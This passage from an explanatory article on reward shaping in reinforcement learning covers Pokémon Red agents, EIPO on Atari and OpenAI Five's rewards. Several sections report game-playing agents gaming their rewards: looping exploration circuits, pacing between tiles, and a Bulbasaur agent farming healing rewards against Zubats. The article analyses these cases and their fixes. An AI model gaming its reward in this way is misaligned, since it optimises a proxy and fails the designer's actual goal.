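*Observations* explains that the flags don't cover every event, so Rubinstein and colleagues had to define four more themselves, including receiving a Lapras (a Pokémon that can learn Surf) and giving the guard his drink. The flags also cover optional events, so buying a museum ticket sets a flag just as beating a gym leader does. The agent receives the flags as part of its observation.

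Rewards for events and exploration did not get the agent through the Team Rocket story. The required steps include finding a switch behind a poster, solving mazes of spinning floor tiles and recovering a key from a defeated guard. A human player learns where to go from the game's dialogue, which the agent can't read. In *Team Rocket Storyline*, Rubinstein and colleagues explain that they considered training a policy that could read the dialogue, but decided to encourage the agent to explore the whole world instead.

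The team then found that general exploration spread the agents across too many areas. According to a reply in the Hacker News discussion, the agents did not concentrate enough in the Rocket hideout and wandered the world "reward hacking", which means earning high reward without meeting the designer's objective. When wild battles were possible, the agents ended up in Lavender Tower fighting Gastly, a ghost Pokémon. The team therefore gave extra reward for being in key areas, which the program identifies by *map ID*, the game's number for each area. In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, the team calls these map rewards their "least favorite addition", but they see no way to remove them while the agent can't understand text.

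Rubinstein and colleagues added a separate reward for the Safari Zone, a park where the player can take only 502 steps per visit. The park contains the item that teaches Surf and a set of gold teeth that the player exchanges for Strength. An ordinary exploration reward gives the agent as much for 502 steps around the entrance as for 502 steps towards these items. They also show the agent how many steps it has left so that it doesn't wander until the visit ends. Their program keeps a separate record of the agent's steps in the Safari Zone and clears it periodically.

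These rewards use more knowledge of the game than the agent's observations do. The team had a rule that the agent should observe nothing a new human player couldn't know, but it did not apply this rule to the reward function, which is based partly on the hideout's importance before the agent can discover it. Someone in the forum discussion objected that this "smuggles in" outside intelligence about the game. The team accepts much of this objection and would like to remove many of the rewards based on game knowledge, but doesn't think it can without slowing down training.

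### Clearing the memory of visited places

At first the team ended each episode after a fixed number of steps, as Whidden had. In the final version, an episode ends only when the agent wins the game or reaches a position from which it can't continue. This creates a problem if the exploration reward is given only once per tile in each episode, because the agent then gets nothing for crossing tiles it has already visited, which the game often requires. For example, the last gym is in Viridian City, which the player first passes through at the beginning of the game.

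Rubinstein and colleagues solved this with *mini-episodes*. After a set number of steps, plus a random extra delay, the program clears its record of the tiles, doors and areas the agent has seen, the characters it has met and the signs it has found. It also clears its record of where the agent has tried to use Cut, Surf and the Pokéflute, including the places where they didn't work. The game continues from the same point, but all of these count as new again, so the agent can earn rewards by returning to Viridian City hours after its first visit.

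The drawback is that the agent can collect the same exploration rewards in every mini-episode, rather than once per game. An agent that knows an easy region of 2,000 tiles can earn the full reward each time by walking round it. Pacing between two tiles is still not worthwhile, but repeating a circuit that takes a whole mini-episode can be. This may be part of why the agents wandered the world when they should have been in the hideout. The extra map rewards counteract this by making the hideout worth more than another circuit.

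Rubinstein and colleagues give the agent a *visited mask* to show which tiles still count as new. The mask is a second image, the same size as the reduced game screen, that marks where the agent has been during the current mini-episode. They report that without it, the agent was more likely to keep revisiting the same areas and never make progress. The policy also has an internal memory, but it covers at most about 1,000 steps, or about seven minutes of play at the pace of Pleines and colleagues' agent.

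### Swarming

Even with these rewards, training stalled for months. Many copies of the game run at once, and because the game is so open, the agents end up in very different places. One may be in a cave while another is in a department store. The team found that this mixture of experience became too random for the policy to improve.

In *The Swarm*, Rubinstein and colleagues describe saving an agent's game state whenever it completes a required objective for the first time. Every other copy of the game then loads that save and continues from there. The team calls this *swarming* and took the idea from Go-Explore, a search method that returns to saved states. They tried other rules for when to trigger a swarm and how many copies to move, but this one worked best.

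Without swarming, the reward function would have to do more to keep agents on the required objectives. The program uses a list of these objectives to decide which achievements count, so an agent that spends its time collecting optional rewards is moved forward as soon as another copy completes a required one. Swarming also means the policy can be much less reliable. Suppose the game consisted of 20 objectives, and an agent had a 10% chance of completing each one before getting stuck. A single agent would complete all 20 about once in 100 billion billion attempts. With 100 independent copies that swarm after each success, the chance that at least one copy completes a given objective is 99.997%, and the chance of completing all 20 is about 99.9%.

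A winning run therefore doesn't show that the policy could play the game from start to finish on its own. Rubinstein and colleagues warn that swarming may keep agents from generalising, since after each swarm no copy practises the earlier parts of the game. To counter this, the program clears its list of completed objectives after each win, so it can trigger swarms for the earlier objectives again.

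### What the program did for the agent

The environment also used scripts to perform some actions automatically. Rubinstein and colleagues tried to limit these scripts to tasks that need human intuition, such as guessing what an item does from its name, and tasks they didn't consider a core part of the game. They used other scripts only to make development easier and later removed them.

| Scripts the team kept | Scripts the team removed |
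|---|---|
| Provide infinite money | Give the Pokémon maximum stats |
| Throw away ordinary items when the bag is full | Turn off wild battles |
| Teach Strength and solve the puzzles that require it | Teach Cut and use it outside battle |
| Teach Surf and use it outside battle | Put drinks in the bag when the player enters the Celadon store |
| Use the Pokéflute | Operate elevators |
| Use Flash, which lights dark caves | |
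| Block the exit from the game's final area | |

Each script removes something the agent would otherwise have to learn from the rewards. With infinite money, for example, the agent can't run out before it has finished in the Safari Zone, so it never has to learn to save. A script also moves the boulders in the Strength puzzles, so the project provides no evidence about whether its rewards could have taught the agent to solve them.

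The team also simplified the route. Every game starts after the early errand that Pleines and colleagues skipped in most of their runs, and the agent begins with a Bulbasaur or a Charmander, both of which can learn Cut. The team planned the route so that the agent would also receive the Lapras.

Rubinstein and colleagues had seen winning runs with each script turned off individually, but had not yet managed a stable run with all of them off. Agents that win with one script off may still fail with all of them off, because the remaining scripts may make up for the missing one. The team suspects that more ablations and better-tuned reward weights would make some scripts unnecessary, especially those for Surf and the Pokéflute. Rubinstein and Whidden also co-wrote the paper by Pleines and colleagues, which includes controlled ablations on the first part of the game.

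### Penalties for going in circles

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, April 2026) is a smaller project that focuses on the game's opening minutes. It trains agents on three separate tasks, each with its own starting point: leaving the player's house, reaching the tall grass outside the first town, and winning the first battle against the player's rival. The rewards come in three levels, called micro, meso and macro.

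| Level | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Moves to a new tile | 1 |
| Micro | Visits a position for the first time | 0.5 |
| Micro | Moves any distance | 0.2 × distance |
| Meso | Crosses into a new map | 10 |
| Meso | Enters a map for the first time in the episode | 5 |
| Meso | Reaches a large unexplored region | 2 |
| Macro | Enters tall grass | 20 |
| Macro | Starts a battle | 10 |
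| Macro | Catches a Pokémon or wins the rival battle | 50 |

The reward for distance has the same flaw as the flat bonus in the corridor. An agent pacing between two tiles earns 0.2 for each one-tile step. If it is next to the tall grass, stepping in would earn it 20 and end the episode, but at the project's discount factor of 0.999, waiting one more step reduces the value of that 20 by only 0.02. Without penalties, the agent does better to pace until just before the time limit and then step into the grass. Mudireddy and Patibandla saw agents pace between two tiles in early experiments, and they attribute it to small rewards for movement.

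The designers responded with penalties, mostly between 0.02 and 0.2. The agent loses a little reward when it visits the same tile more than three times in an episode, and more after five visits. It also loses reward when its last 20 actions contain a repetitive pattern, or when it keeps returning to within a short distance of an earlier position. Several of these penalties together can outweigh the 0.2 reward for pacing. Removing the distance reward would have removed the incentive to pace. The system also gives a small bonus for breaking out of a repetitive pattern, which an agent can earn only after falling into one.

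The penalties had to be mild. When Mudireddy and Patibandla tried values about ten times larger, training collapsed because the penalties outweighed the positive rewards.

In samples of 1,000 episodes each, the share of *loop episodes* fell from 41.2% without the penalties to 4.7% with them. An episode counts as a loop episode if the agent visits one tile more than ten times or the pattern detector triggers more than 20 times. The penalties target the same two quantities, so the drop mainly shows that the agent learned to avoid the penalties. An agent could still walk ten times round a ring of 12 tiles without counting as looping if the pattern detector missed it, because it would visit each tile only ten times.

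A better test would compare how often the agents complete the tasks with and without the penalties. Mudireddy and Patibandla give success rates only for the full system: about 65% for leaving the house, 60% for reaching the grass and 50% for the rival battle.

The agent also loses 0.1 after pressing the same button three times in a row, and a further 0.2 after five. Mudireddy and Patibandla removed the Start and Select buttons, which open menus; at one point the agent had learned to save the game. After these changes, movement rose from 27.2% of actions to 68.2%. The distribution of actions also became more even, with its entropy rising from 1.21 to 1.82 bits, which they describe as a gain of about 50% in exploration efficiency. But entropy measures only how varied the button presses are, so an agent that pressed all seven buttons at random would score the maximum, 2.81 bits, while exploring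 very badly.

Some of the failures were not caused by the rewards. In Pokémon Red, the first press of a direction turns the character and the second moves it. When the environment treated one press as one step, the agent spun on the spot, and a reward for reaching new tiles could do little to prevent this. Mudireddy and Patibandla fixed the problem by having the program press the direction twice for every move.

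Their test of the visited mask is more informative, because it changes what the agent sees but not its rewards. They trained agents on the second task for 300,000 steps with and without the mask. With it, the agent covered 41% of the first town's tiles instead of 12%, and visited 48.1 different positions per episode instead of 34.2. These results are hard to reconcile, since coverage more than tripled while the number of positions grew by only about 41%. Both increased with the mask, though, and Rubinstein and colleagues also saw in the full game that an agent explores better when it can see which tiles will still earn it a reward.

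## What happened when each Pokémon Red reward was removed or enlarged

The other Pokémon Red projects changed rewards, scripts and observations together, so it is hard to tell what any single reward contributed. This is easier to see with an *ablation*, in which researchers remove or change one component, leave everything else alone, and train again. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of their paper, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) did this for three of the four rewards they gave their agent.

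### Seven milestones and four rewards

The task covers about 20% of the game. The agent starts with Squirtle, just after the early errand, and has seven milestones to complete: reaching Viridian Forest, beating Brock, reaching Mt. Moon, reaching Cerulean City, beating the second gym leader (Misty), finishing a quest for a man called Bill, and defeating a Team Rocket thief. The researchers measure progress by the number of milestones completed, but this number isn't part of the reward function, which is the sum of four terms.

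Two of these are the event reward of 2 and the exploration reward of 0.005 per new tile. The third pays the agent when its Pokémon regain health:

healing reward = 2.5 × Σ (health after − health before) / maximum health

The sum includes every Pokémon in the party, up to six. The agent earns this reward when it visits a Pokémon Center, uses a potion or gains a level, but it loses nothing when its Pokémon take damage.

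The fourth term depends on L, the total level of the party:

level reward = 0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4)

Each level is therefore worth 0.5 until the party's total level reaches 22, which the researchers considered reasonable for fighting Misty, and 0.125 after that. They wanted the agent to train and catch Pokémon early on without spending the rest of the episode fighting wild ones. The formula gives a running total of the reward, but the agent presumably receives only the increase at each step. Otherwise, a party at 22 would earn 11 per step and the other rewards would hardly matter.

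An episode ends only when the agent runs out of steps. It starts with 10,240 and gains 2,048 for each event it completes, so completing 44 events brings the total to over 100,000. Skilled players finished the whole task in an average of 16,842 steps over thirty playthroughs.

For each condition, Pleines and colleagues trained five agents with different *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. They tested each agent for 30 episodes at each of 25 points during training. The results below are averages, followed by ± the standard deviation across the five runs, which describes how much the individual agents differ. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this is different from a confidence interval, which describes how precisely the researchers know the average.

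### What each reward is worth in tiles

The formulas imply exchange rates between the things the agent can do.

| Achievement | Reward | Equivalent in new tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a new tile | 0.005 | 1 |
| Gain a level, party total above 22 | 0.125 | 25 |
| Gain a level, party total up to 22 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Complete an event, such as winning a gym badge | 2 | 400 |
| Heal one Pokémon from empty to full | 2.5 | 500 |
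| Heal six Pokémon from empty to full | 15 | 3,000 |

Healing one fainted Pokémon earns more reward than winning a gym badge. Catching a level-8 Pokémon while the party's total level is low earns a reward of 4, the same as two badges.

Healing is the only reward the agent can earn without limit, because a Pokémon can lose and regain health any number of times. The agent can complete each event once and discover each tile once per episode, and Pokémon don't lose levels, so they can't gain the same level twice.

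These are the main results:

| Rewards | Milestones (of 7) | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Tiles visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No level reward | 4.60 ± 0.7 | 95% | 79% | 31% | 4,560 |
| All four (the baseline) | 4.19 ± 0.2 | 99% | 85% | 27% | 4,275 |
| No healing reward | 3.94 ± 0.2 | 99% | 91% | 7% | 5,637 |
| Exploration reward × 10 | 1.04 ± 0.1 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 |
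| No exploration reward | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 |

### Too little and too much reward for exploring

Removing the exploration reward hurt the agent's performance more than any other change to the rewards. Without it, the agent saw about 35 tiles per episode and never reached Viridian Forest.

Multiplying the exploration reward by ten was almost as bad as removing it. The agent beat Brock in about 4% of test episodes and visited fewer tiles than the baseline agent. At the higher rate, an event is worth only 40 new tiles, so if a trainer battle takes more than 40 button presses, the agent earns more by walking over new ground while any is left. But the player has to beat Brock before going on to Mt. Moon, so an agent that neglects fighting eventually runs out of new ground.

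The time limit makes this worse, because an agent that completes few events gets little extra time. When Pleines and colleagues gave the same agent a fixed 81,920 steps per episode, it did reach Cerulean City, though it still avoided battles and menus to save steps for exploring. Whidden's agent also ran for a fixed 81,920 steps and did better with the larger reward. How much harm a tenfold exploration reward does therefore depends on the rule for ending an episode.

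### Doing without the level reward

The agents trained without the level reward reached the most milestones, 4.60 compared with 4.19 for the baseline. This is weak evidence that the level reward does harm.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard error of an average as s/√N, where s is the standard deviation and N is the number of runs. For five runs, the standard error is 0.7/√5 ≈ 0.31 without the level reward and 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.09 with it. The difference of 0.41 then has a standard error of about 0.33, so it could easily have arisen by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns about this combination of few training runs and highly variable results.

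Pleines and colleagues report the best of the 25 test points for each condition, which also favors the more variable condition. The best of 25 noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value, especially when the noise is larger.

The completion rates for the seven milestones should add up to the average number of milestones reached. They do for the baseline, if every agent reached Viridian Forest. Without the level reward, they add up to at most 4.31 rather than the reported 4.60, so the real advantage of removing that reward may be closer to 0.1 milestones than to 0.4.

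Removing the reward changed the agent's behavior more clearly than its progress. Its average party shrank from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6, and it often ran from wild Pokémon. Yet its strongest Pokémon reached about level 27 with or without the reward. Pleines and colleagues explain that trainer battles, which already earn the event reward, give enough experience in this part of the game. They expect the small party to become a serious obstacle later.

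Having only one Pokémon can be a problem even early in the game. A poisoned Pokémon loses health every few steps as the player walks. If Squirtle is the only Pokémon and faints, the player *blacks out* and returns to the last Pokémon Center visited, or to the home town if they haven't visited one. A second Pokémon prevents this.

### Events are not the same as progress

Pleines and colleagues didn't remove or enlarge the event reward, so they didn't test its effect directly. In the human playthroughs, people completed about 50 events on the way to all seven milestones, while the baseline agent completed about 52 events per episode and reached only 4.19 milestones.

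Agents often skipped Misty. Her water Pokémon are hard to beat, especially for Charmander, and the player can reach the next city without beating her. Optional events also earn the same reward as required ones. Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need a larger reward.

A larger reward might not solve the problem agents have with Bill's quest. The player has to do three things in Bill's house in the right order, and leaving early resets the quest. Agents that played with faster text and no battle animations reached the house in 71% of episodes but completed the quest in only 19%. Agents with a built-in memory, which had the same rewards, reached the house in 49% of episodes and completed the quest in 48%. Memory therefore seems to help, although the memory agents' results varied widely between runs (3.93 ± 2.2 milestones).

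None of the agents reached the third gym. A tree blocks the way, and to remove it the player has to teach a Pokémon Cut and then select the move from a menu. Nothing earlier in the game requires this, and the reward function includes no reward for the steps involved.

### How Bulbasaur turned healing into an income

In one experiment, Pleines and colleagues had the agent start with Bulbasaur instead of Squirtle and left the rewards unchanged. The agent reached Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes and Cerulean City in none.

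The agent had found a way to keep earning rewards for healing. Mt. Moon is full of wild Zubats, which drain an opponent's health with a move called Leech Life. Bulbasaur has a similar move, Leech Seed, so the two Pokémon can drain each other for a very long time. The agent earned a reward every time Bulbasaur regained some health. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent walked to a Pokémon Center, collected another healing reward and started again.

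The Bulbasaur agent healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the baseline agent. The Bulbasaur agent's total reward from events was at most 61 per episode. If its average heal restored more than about 6% of one Pokémon's health, it earned more from healing than from events.

The standard deviation was only 0.1 milestones because none of the five Bulbasaur agents got past Mt. Moon. Among the Charmander agents, the memory agents and the agents that chose their own starter, at least one in five from each group fell into a similar habit of fighting wild Pokémon near the home town and going back to the player's mother, who heals the party for free.

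The flaw is the one that sent the simulated bicycle round in circles, since losing health costs the agent nothing.

### Charging for damage

The healing reward can be rewritten as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Let h be the sum of the health fractions of the party, so that one Pokémon at 60% gives h = 0.6. Set the potential to Φ = 2.5h, and to zero when the episode ends. The agent then receives

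γ × 2.5h(next state) − 2.5h(current state)

This is nearly the same as the original reward when health rises, but when health falls, the agent now loses about as much as it would earn by regaining it.

Suppose a Zubat drains Bulbasaur from 60% to 50%, Leech Seed restores it to 60% five steps later, and the cycle takes ten steps in all. (The real timing will differ, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) With γ = 0.997, the rewards are:

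| Part of the cycle | Original reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Health falls from 60% to 50% | 0 | −0.254 |
| Four steps at 50% | 0 | −0.015 |
| Health rises from 50% to 60% | 0.25 | 0.246 |
| Four steps at 60% | 0 | −0.018 |
| **One cycle, discounted** | 0.246 | −0.044 |
| **Repeated for ever, discounted** | 8.3 | −1.5 |

Under the original reward, the cycle of fighting Zubats is worth 8.3. To earn that much from events, the agent would have to complete one about every 70 steps. On average, events come at least 2,048 steps apart, because each one extends the episode by 2,048 steps and the agent plays until time runs out. Fighting Zubats forever therefore gave the agent a higher return than finishing the task.

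The potential-based reward lowers the agent's return by 1.5 over the cycle, which is the potential Bulbasaur started with. It lowers the return by the same amount in the long run if the agent leaves the cave or plays in any other way from that state. The fight therefore adds nothing to the agent's return compared with walking on, and by walking on the agent can still earn the rewards for events and new tiles.

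A simpler version leaves out γ and gives a reward of 2.5 times the change in h, whether health rises or falls. The rewards in each cycle then add up to zero before discounting. The poke-env tutorial *Reinforcement learning with the OpenAI Gym wrapper* already treats gains and losses alike when training battle agents, rewarding an agent for the health its opponent loses and penalizing it equally for its own losses.

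Penalizing damage might slow down learning, though. If Squirtle lost 60% of its health in a trainer battle, the agent would lose about 1.5 in reward before it earned the 2 for winning. If the agent lost the battle, it would get only the penalty. An agent that hadn't yet learned that healing earns back the lost reward might start avoiding battles, much as Whidden's agent avoided Pokémon Centers. Pleines and colleagues didn't train an agent with a damage penalty, so there is no evidence of how serious this problem would be.

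### What removing the healing reward cost

They did try removing the healing reward altogether, with several different starts.

| Start | Milestones with the reward | Milestones without it | Cerulean City with it | Cerulean City without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle (baseline) | 4.19 ± 0.2 | 3.94 ± 0.2 | 85% | 91% |
| Squirtle, fast text | 4.40 ± 0.8 | 3.77 ± 0.5 | 93% | 73% |
| Agent chooses | 3.43 ± 1.7 | 3.40 ± 0.4 | 75% | 45% |
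| Charmander | 3.03 ± 1.6 | 3.73 ± 0.2 | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 2.89 ± 0.1 | 3.18 ± 0.3 | 0% | 26% |

Removing the reward hurt the Squirtle agents, which had mostly not been exploiting it, and helped the Charmander and Bulbasaur agents, which had. The baseline lost 0.25 milestones, or about two standard errors. This loss is smaller than the gain from removing the level reward, but somewhat better supported.

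Removing the healing reward also made the Charmander results much more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 1.6 to 0.2, and all five runs did about equally well. With the reward, some runs had found the trick with the player's mother and got stuck, while others never found it.

Removing the healing reward hurt performance late in the task. No agent without it ever completed Bill's quest, and at most 12% of episodes in any of the five conditions included a win over Misty. These agents rarely visited Pokémon Centers, averaging at most 0.04 visits per episode, compared with about 19 for the baseline agent.

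Pleines and colleagues attribute the loss from removing the healing reward mainly to where the player wakes up after a blackout. The baseline agent blacked out about nine times per episode with the reward and ten times without it, so the reward didn't prevent many defeats. But an agent that has never visited a Pokémon Center returns to the home town, sometimes from as far away as Cerulean City, and has to repeat the journey.

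The healing reward therefore helped largely by accident. It rewarded the agent for regaining health, and the agent also got a better place to restart. A one-off reward for the first visit to each Pokémon Center would encourage the agent to get that restart point directly, and the agent could not collect it by fighting Zubats. Pleines and colleagues conclude that the healing reward needs rethinking but don't test a replacement.

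### Why the agent chose Charmander

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the starting Pokémon. When they let the agent choose, it consistently took Charmander, which is the quickest to reach but a poor choice against Brock.

With all four rewards, Charmander agents beat Brock in 69% of episodes and Squirtle agents in 99%, but some of the Charmander agents spent their time healing, so it is fairer to compare agents without the healing reward. Without it, Charmander agents beat Brock 94% of the time but needed about 11,700 steps, while Squirtle agents needed about 5,500.

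Bulbasaur did worse than Squirtle or Charmander, with 3.18 milestones. Its plant attacks should be strong against Brock's rock Pokémon, but Pleines and colleagues point out that it learns its main one, Vine Whip, only at level 15 and can use it just ten times before resting. Squirtle and Charmander learn comparable attacks at levels 8 and 9. An agent would have to connect its choice at the start with these later differences.

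With an effective horizon of 333 steps and the fight with Brock more than 3,000 steps away, it can't do that in practice.

A rough calculation shows how much more patient the agent would have to be. Choosing a starter earns 2 for the event and, at level 5, another 2.5 from the level reward. One extra button press therefore costs 4.5 × (1 − γ). Suppose Squirtle raises the chance of beating Brock by 30 percentage points, the gap between the agents with all four rewards. This is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 at the time of the fight. If the fight comes after 3,000 steps, Squirtle is the better choice only when

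0.6 × γ³⁰⁰⁰ > 4.5 × (1 − γ)

which requires γ above about 0.9985. In the runs where the agent chose its own starter, it took 6,485 steps on average to beat Brock, and at that distance γ would have to be above about 0.9992. A discount factor that high would also have affected every other decision in the game.

When the agent chose Charmander, the reward for beating Brock was worth less than avoiding one extra button press, and this would have been true even if the designer had made the reward ten times larger. The choice didn't involve a loop or a badly chosen weight.

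### How far the results generalize

Pleines and colleagues acknowledge that training remained unstable and that their learning curves would be hard to tell apart if standard deviations were drawn in. For example, agents that chose their own starter took Charmander and beat Misty in 29% of episodes, while agents that started with Charmander beat her in 2%. The first group also had to complete the early errand, but that hardly explains the gap. The standard deviation in that group was 40 percentage points, so one or two successful runs could account for most of the difference. Mudireddy and Patibandla call reproducing the results "non-trivial".

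Five runs are enough to trust the large effects, such as an agent getting stuck after seeing only 35 tiles or healing an excessive 399 times per episode. The rankings among the best conditions are much less certain. The experiments also changed one reward at a time and tested only one enlarged value, so they don't show how the rewards interact or whether, for example, doubling the exploration reward would have helped.

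Almost every agent also began from the same saved position, so these agents, like Whidden's, may have learned button sequences that work only from there. Pleines and colleagues didn't test whether their agents could play from a different start. They suggest training on randomized versions of the game to make the agents more robust.

Campese and Moschitti, in *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, tested Pokémon Red agents on 48 starting positions not used in training. They trained a network on recorded play, then froze it and fed its output to a PPO policy. These agents earned two to eight times as much reward from the new positions as agents with several other kinds of network, including an untrained one. An agent's performance from an unfamiliar start can therefore depend heavily on how it processes its observations, which none of the reward ablations varied.

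## Setting the weights and returning to the final goal

A reward function that adds several terms together works like a price list. In the Pokémon Red reward function of Pleines and colleagues, for example, one completed event was worth as much as 400 new tiles. Let E, M and F be the discounted sums of exploration, milestone and final-goal rewards that a policy collects. Training then raises the expected value of

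G = w_E × E + w_M × M + w_F × F

where the three weights are the prices. If the designer doubles w_E, it becomes worthwhile for the agent to give up twice as much of M or F for the same amount of exploration. Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, although the overall size of the rewards can still affect how well a neural network learns.

How much each reward term influences the agent's behavior depends on its weight and on how often and how soon the agent can collect it. A reward of w on each of the next n steps adds w(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return, while a single reward of W on the nth step adds γⁿ⁻¹W.

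Suppose an agent has 2,000 steps left. It can use them all to reach the final goal, which gives a reward of 50 on the last step and nothing before that, or it can stay where it is and collect 0.01 on every step. Without discounting, the goal is better, because staying earns a total of only 20.

| Discount factor γ | 0.01 on each of 2,000 steps | 50 on the last step | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
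| 0.997 | 3.33 | 0.12 | Stay |
| 0.999 | 8.65 | 6.77 | Stay |
| 0.9995 | 12.64 | 18.40 | Final goal |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | Final goal |

At γ = 0.997, staying to collect the small reward is worth 27 times as much as pursuing the final goal, even though the final reward is 5,000 times as large. To make the goal the better choice, the designer would have to raise the final reward to about 1,350, cut the small reward to less than 0.0004, or raise the discount factor.

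A reward term's influence on the agent's decisions depends on how much the term differs between the agent's options. If every policy the agent might adopt collects 100 for exploration, that 100 favors none of them, even if it makes up most of the return. A designer who plots how much each term contributes to the total can therefore misjudge which one is shaping the agent's behavior.

### Fading the extra rewards out

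One way to return to the final goal is to lower the weight on shaping rewards as training goes on. With a simple linear schedule, the weight after i updates is

β(i) = β₀ × max(0, 1 − i/N)

After N updates the agent trains on the task's own reward alone.

The designer has to guess N. If the weight reaches zero before the agent can reach the task's rewards, the agent has almost no reward to learn from. If it reaches zero too late, the agent may have spent most of its training on habits it has to unlearn. The agent may also still depend on the shaping reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues saw performance collapse as they faded out the reward for novelty.

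Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, got better results from fading across 61 Atari games. They lowered the weight of the same novelty reward, random network distillation (RND), to a preset minimum, and this version did better overall than ordinary RND with a fixed weight. But it also rescaled the game's score, which helped by itself, so fading may not explain the whole gain. On the games where RND beats an agent trained on the score alone, fading made almost no difference to the average result. The two studies are therefore compatible, since most Atari games need much less exploration than Montezuma's Revenge.

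### Keeping bonuses from lowering the score

A fading schedule reduces the exploration reward's weight over time, regardless of how the agent performs. Chen and colleagues proposed adjusting the weight according to whether the exploration reward is lowering the agent's score. Ideally, the agent would maximise score plus exploration reward, provided that its score equals the best any policy could achieve. Exploration rewards could then only affect the choice between policies that achieve this best score.

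Nobody knows the best achievable score, so the method, *extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation* (EIPO), uses a second policy as a stand-in. This score-only policy trains on the game's score. The mixed policy trains on

(1 + α) × score + exploration reward

where α is a number that the algorithm adjusts. Relative to the score, the price of exploration is 1/(1 + α), so it's 1 when α is 0 and one fifth when α is 4. Training alternates between two stages:

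1. The score-only policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from that experience. When the mixed policy stops improving, the algorithm compares the scores of the two policies. It raises α if the mixed policy scores lower and reduces α if it scores higher.
2. The mixed policy plays, and the score-only policy learns from that experience. This lets the score-only policy learn to collect rewards that exploration has uncovered.

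The method relies on the two policies staying similar, because each learns from games that the other played.

Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO on a small map. The goal, at the top, gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends there. A corridor at the bottom contains dots that change position every episode, so they keep looking new. The RND agent kept going to the corridor and did worse than an agent with no exploration reward. EIPO did slightly better than both. Its α fell for the first half-million steps, which favored exploration, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

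On the Atari games, a run of RND had an estimated probability of 0.49 of beating a run of the score-only baseline on the same game, so adding the exploration reward gave no overall advantage. EIPO beat the baseline with probability 0.65 and the fading version with probability 0.59. In most games α rose during training, as a fading schedule assumes. In Carnival, though, α fell near the end, and performance jumped at the same time. A schedule that only reduces exploration would not have allowed this late increase in exploration.

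They also searched for the best fixed weight in a few games and found no simple rule. James Bond, for example, is thought to need little exploration, but a high weight on the RND reward worked better than a low one.

EIPO helps mainly by avoiding harm in games that need little exploration. In the games where RND already helped, EIPO's average was only slightly higher than that of RND with a rescaled score (436 against 427), and the uncertainty was far larger than the gap. The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with a curiosity reward and kept the same settings.

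The constraint is also weaker in practice than in theory, because EIPO compares the mixed policy with the best score-only policy it has found, which may be poor. In a long game where neither policy has earned a point, the comparison provides no basis for changing α. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could balance other shaping rewards, such as those for milestones, but they didn't test this.

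### OpenAI Five

Designers can also raise the discount factor during training, which shifts weight towards the final goal without changing the size of any reward, as the table of staying and finishing shows. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019.

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other team's base, called the Ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the rewards in full, and these are the main ones:

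| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy Ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero |
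| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

The designers set a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy because a kill also brings the hero a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards. Without the penalty, the total reward for a kill would have been too high. The weight for an event therefore has to take account of every other reward that the event triggers.

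The reward for winning starts out lower than the reward for destroying a barracks. Heroes become much more powerful as the game goes on and earn rewards faster, so training would have concentrated on the late game. To prevent this, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 40 minutes, destroying a barracks is worth 0.78, while winning is still worth 5.

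OpenAI Five trained mostly by playing Dota 2 against itself. Because anything that helps one team in the game hurts the other, the program subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. For example, if every hero on both sides collected 100 gold, each would get a reward of 0.6 before the subtraction and zero after it. This prevented two teams from both doing well by leaving each other alone, since a team gained reward only by getting ahead of its opponent.

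**Team spirit.** The designers also had to decide how far teammates should share rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ) × ρ + τ × ρ̄

where τ is the *team spirit*. Suppose one hero earns 2 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.4. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 1.52 and each teammate 0.12. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.4.

The final goal is a team goal, so the designers ultimately wanted τ = 1. But sharing rewards makes early learning harder, because a hero then gets rewards for things it had no part in. The designers therefore started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In a smaller experiment on early training, τ = 0 worked best at first, but intermediate values soon did better. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best late in training but didn't test this.

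Over the same run, the effective horizon was raised from 60 seconds of game time to 840. A win 20 minutes away counts for about two billionths of its value with the 60-second horizon and 24% with the 840-second one. So the agents could learn to fight and gather gold first, and the result of the game came to matter more once they were skilled enough to influence it.

**Training on wins alone.** The researchers also ran a small experiment in which the only reward came from winning or losing. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 100 for that program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It needed far more experience than an agent with the shaped rewards, and it seemed to play the early game less well. The experiment also lengthened the horizon from three minutes to an hour, so it doesn't isolate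 the effect of the rewards.

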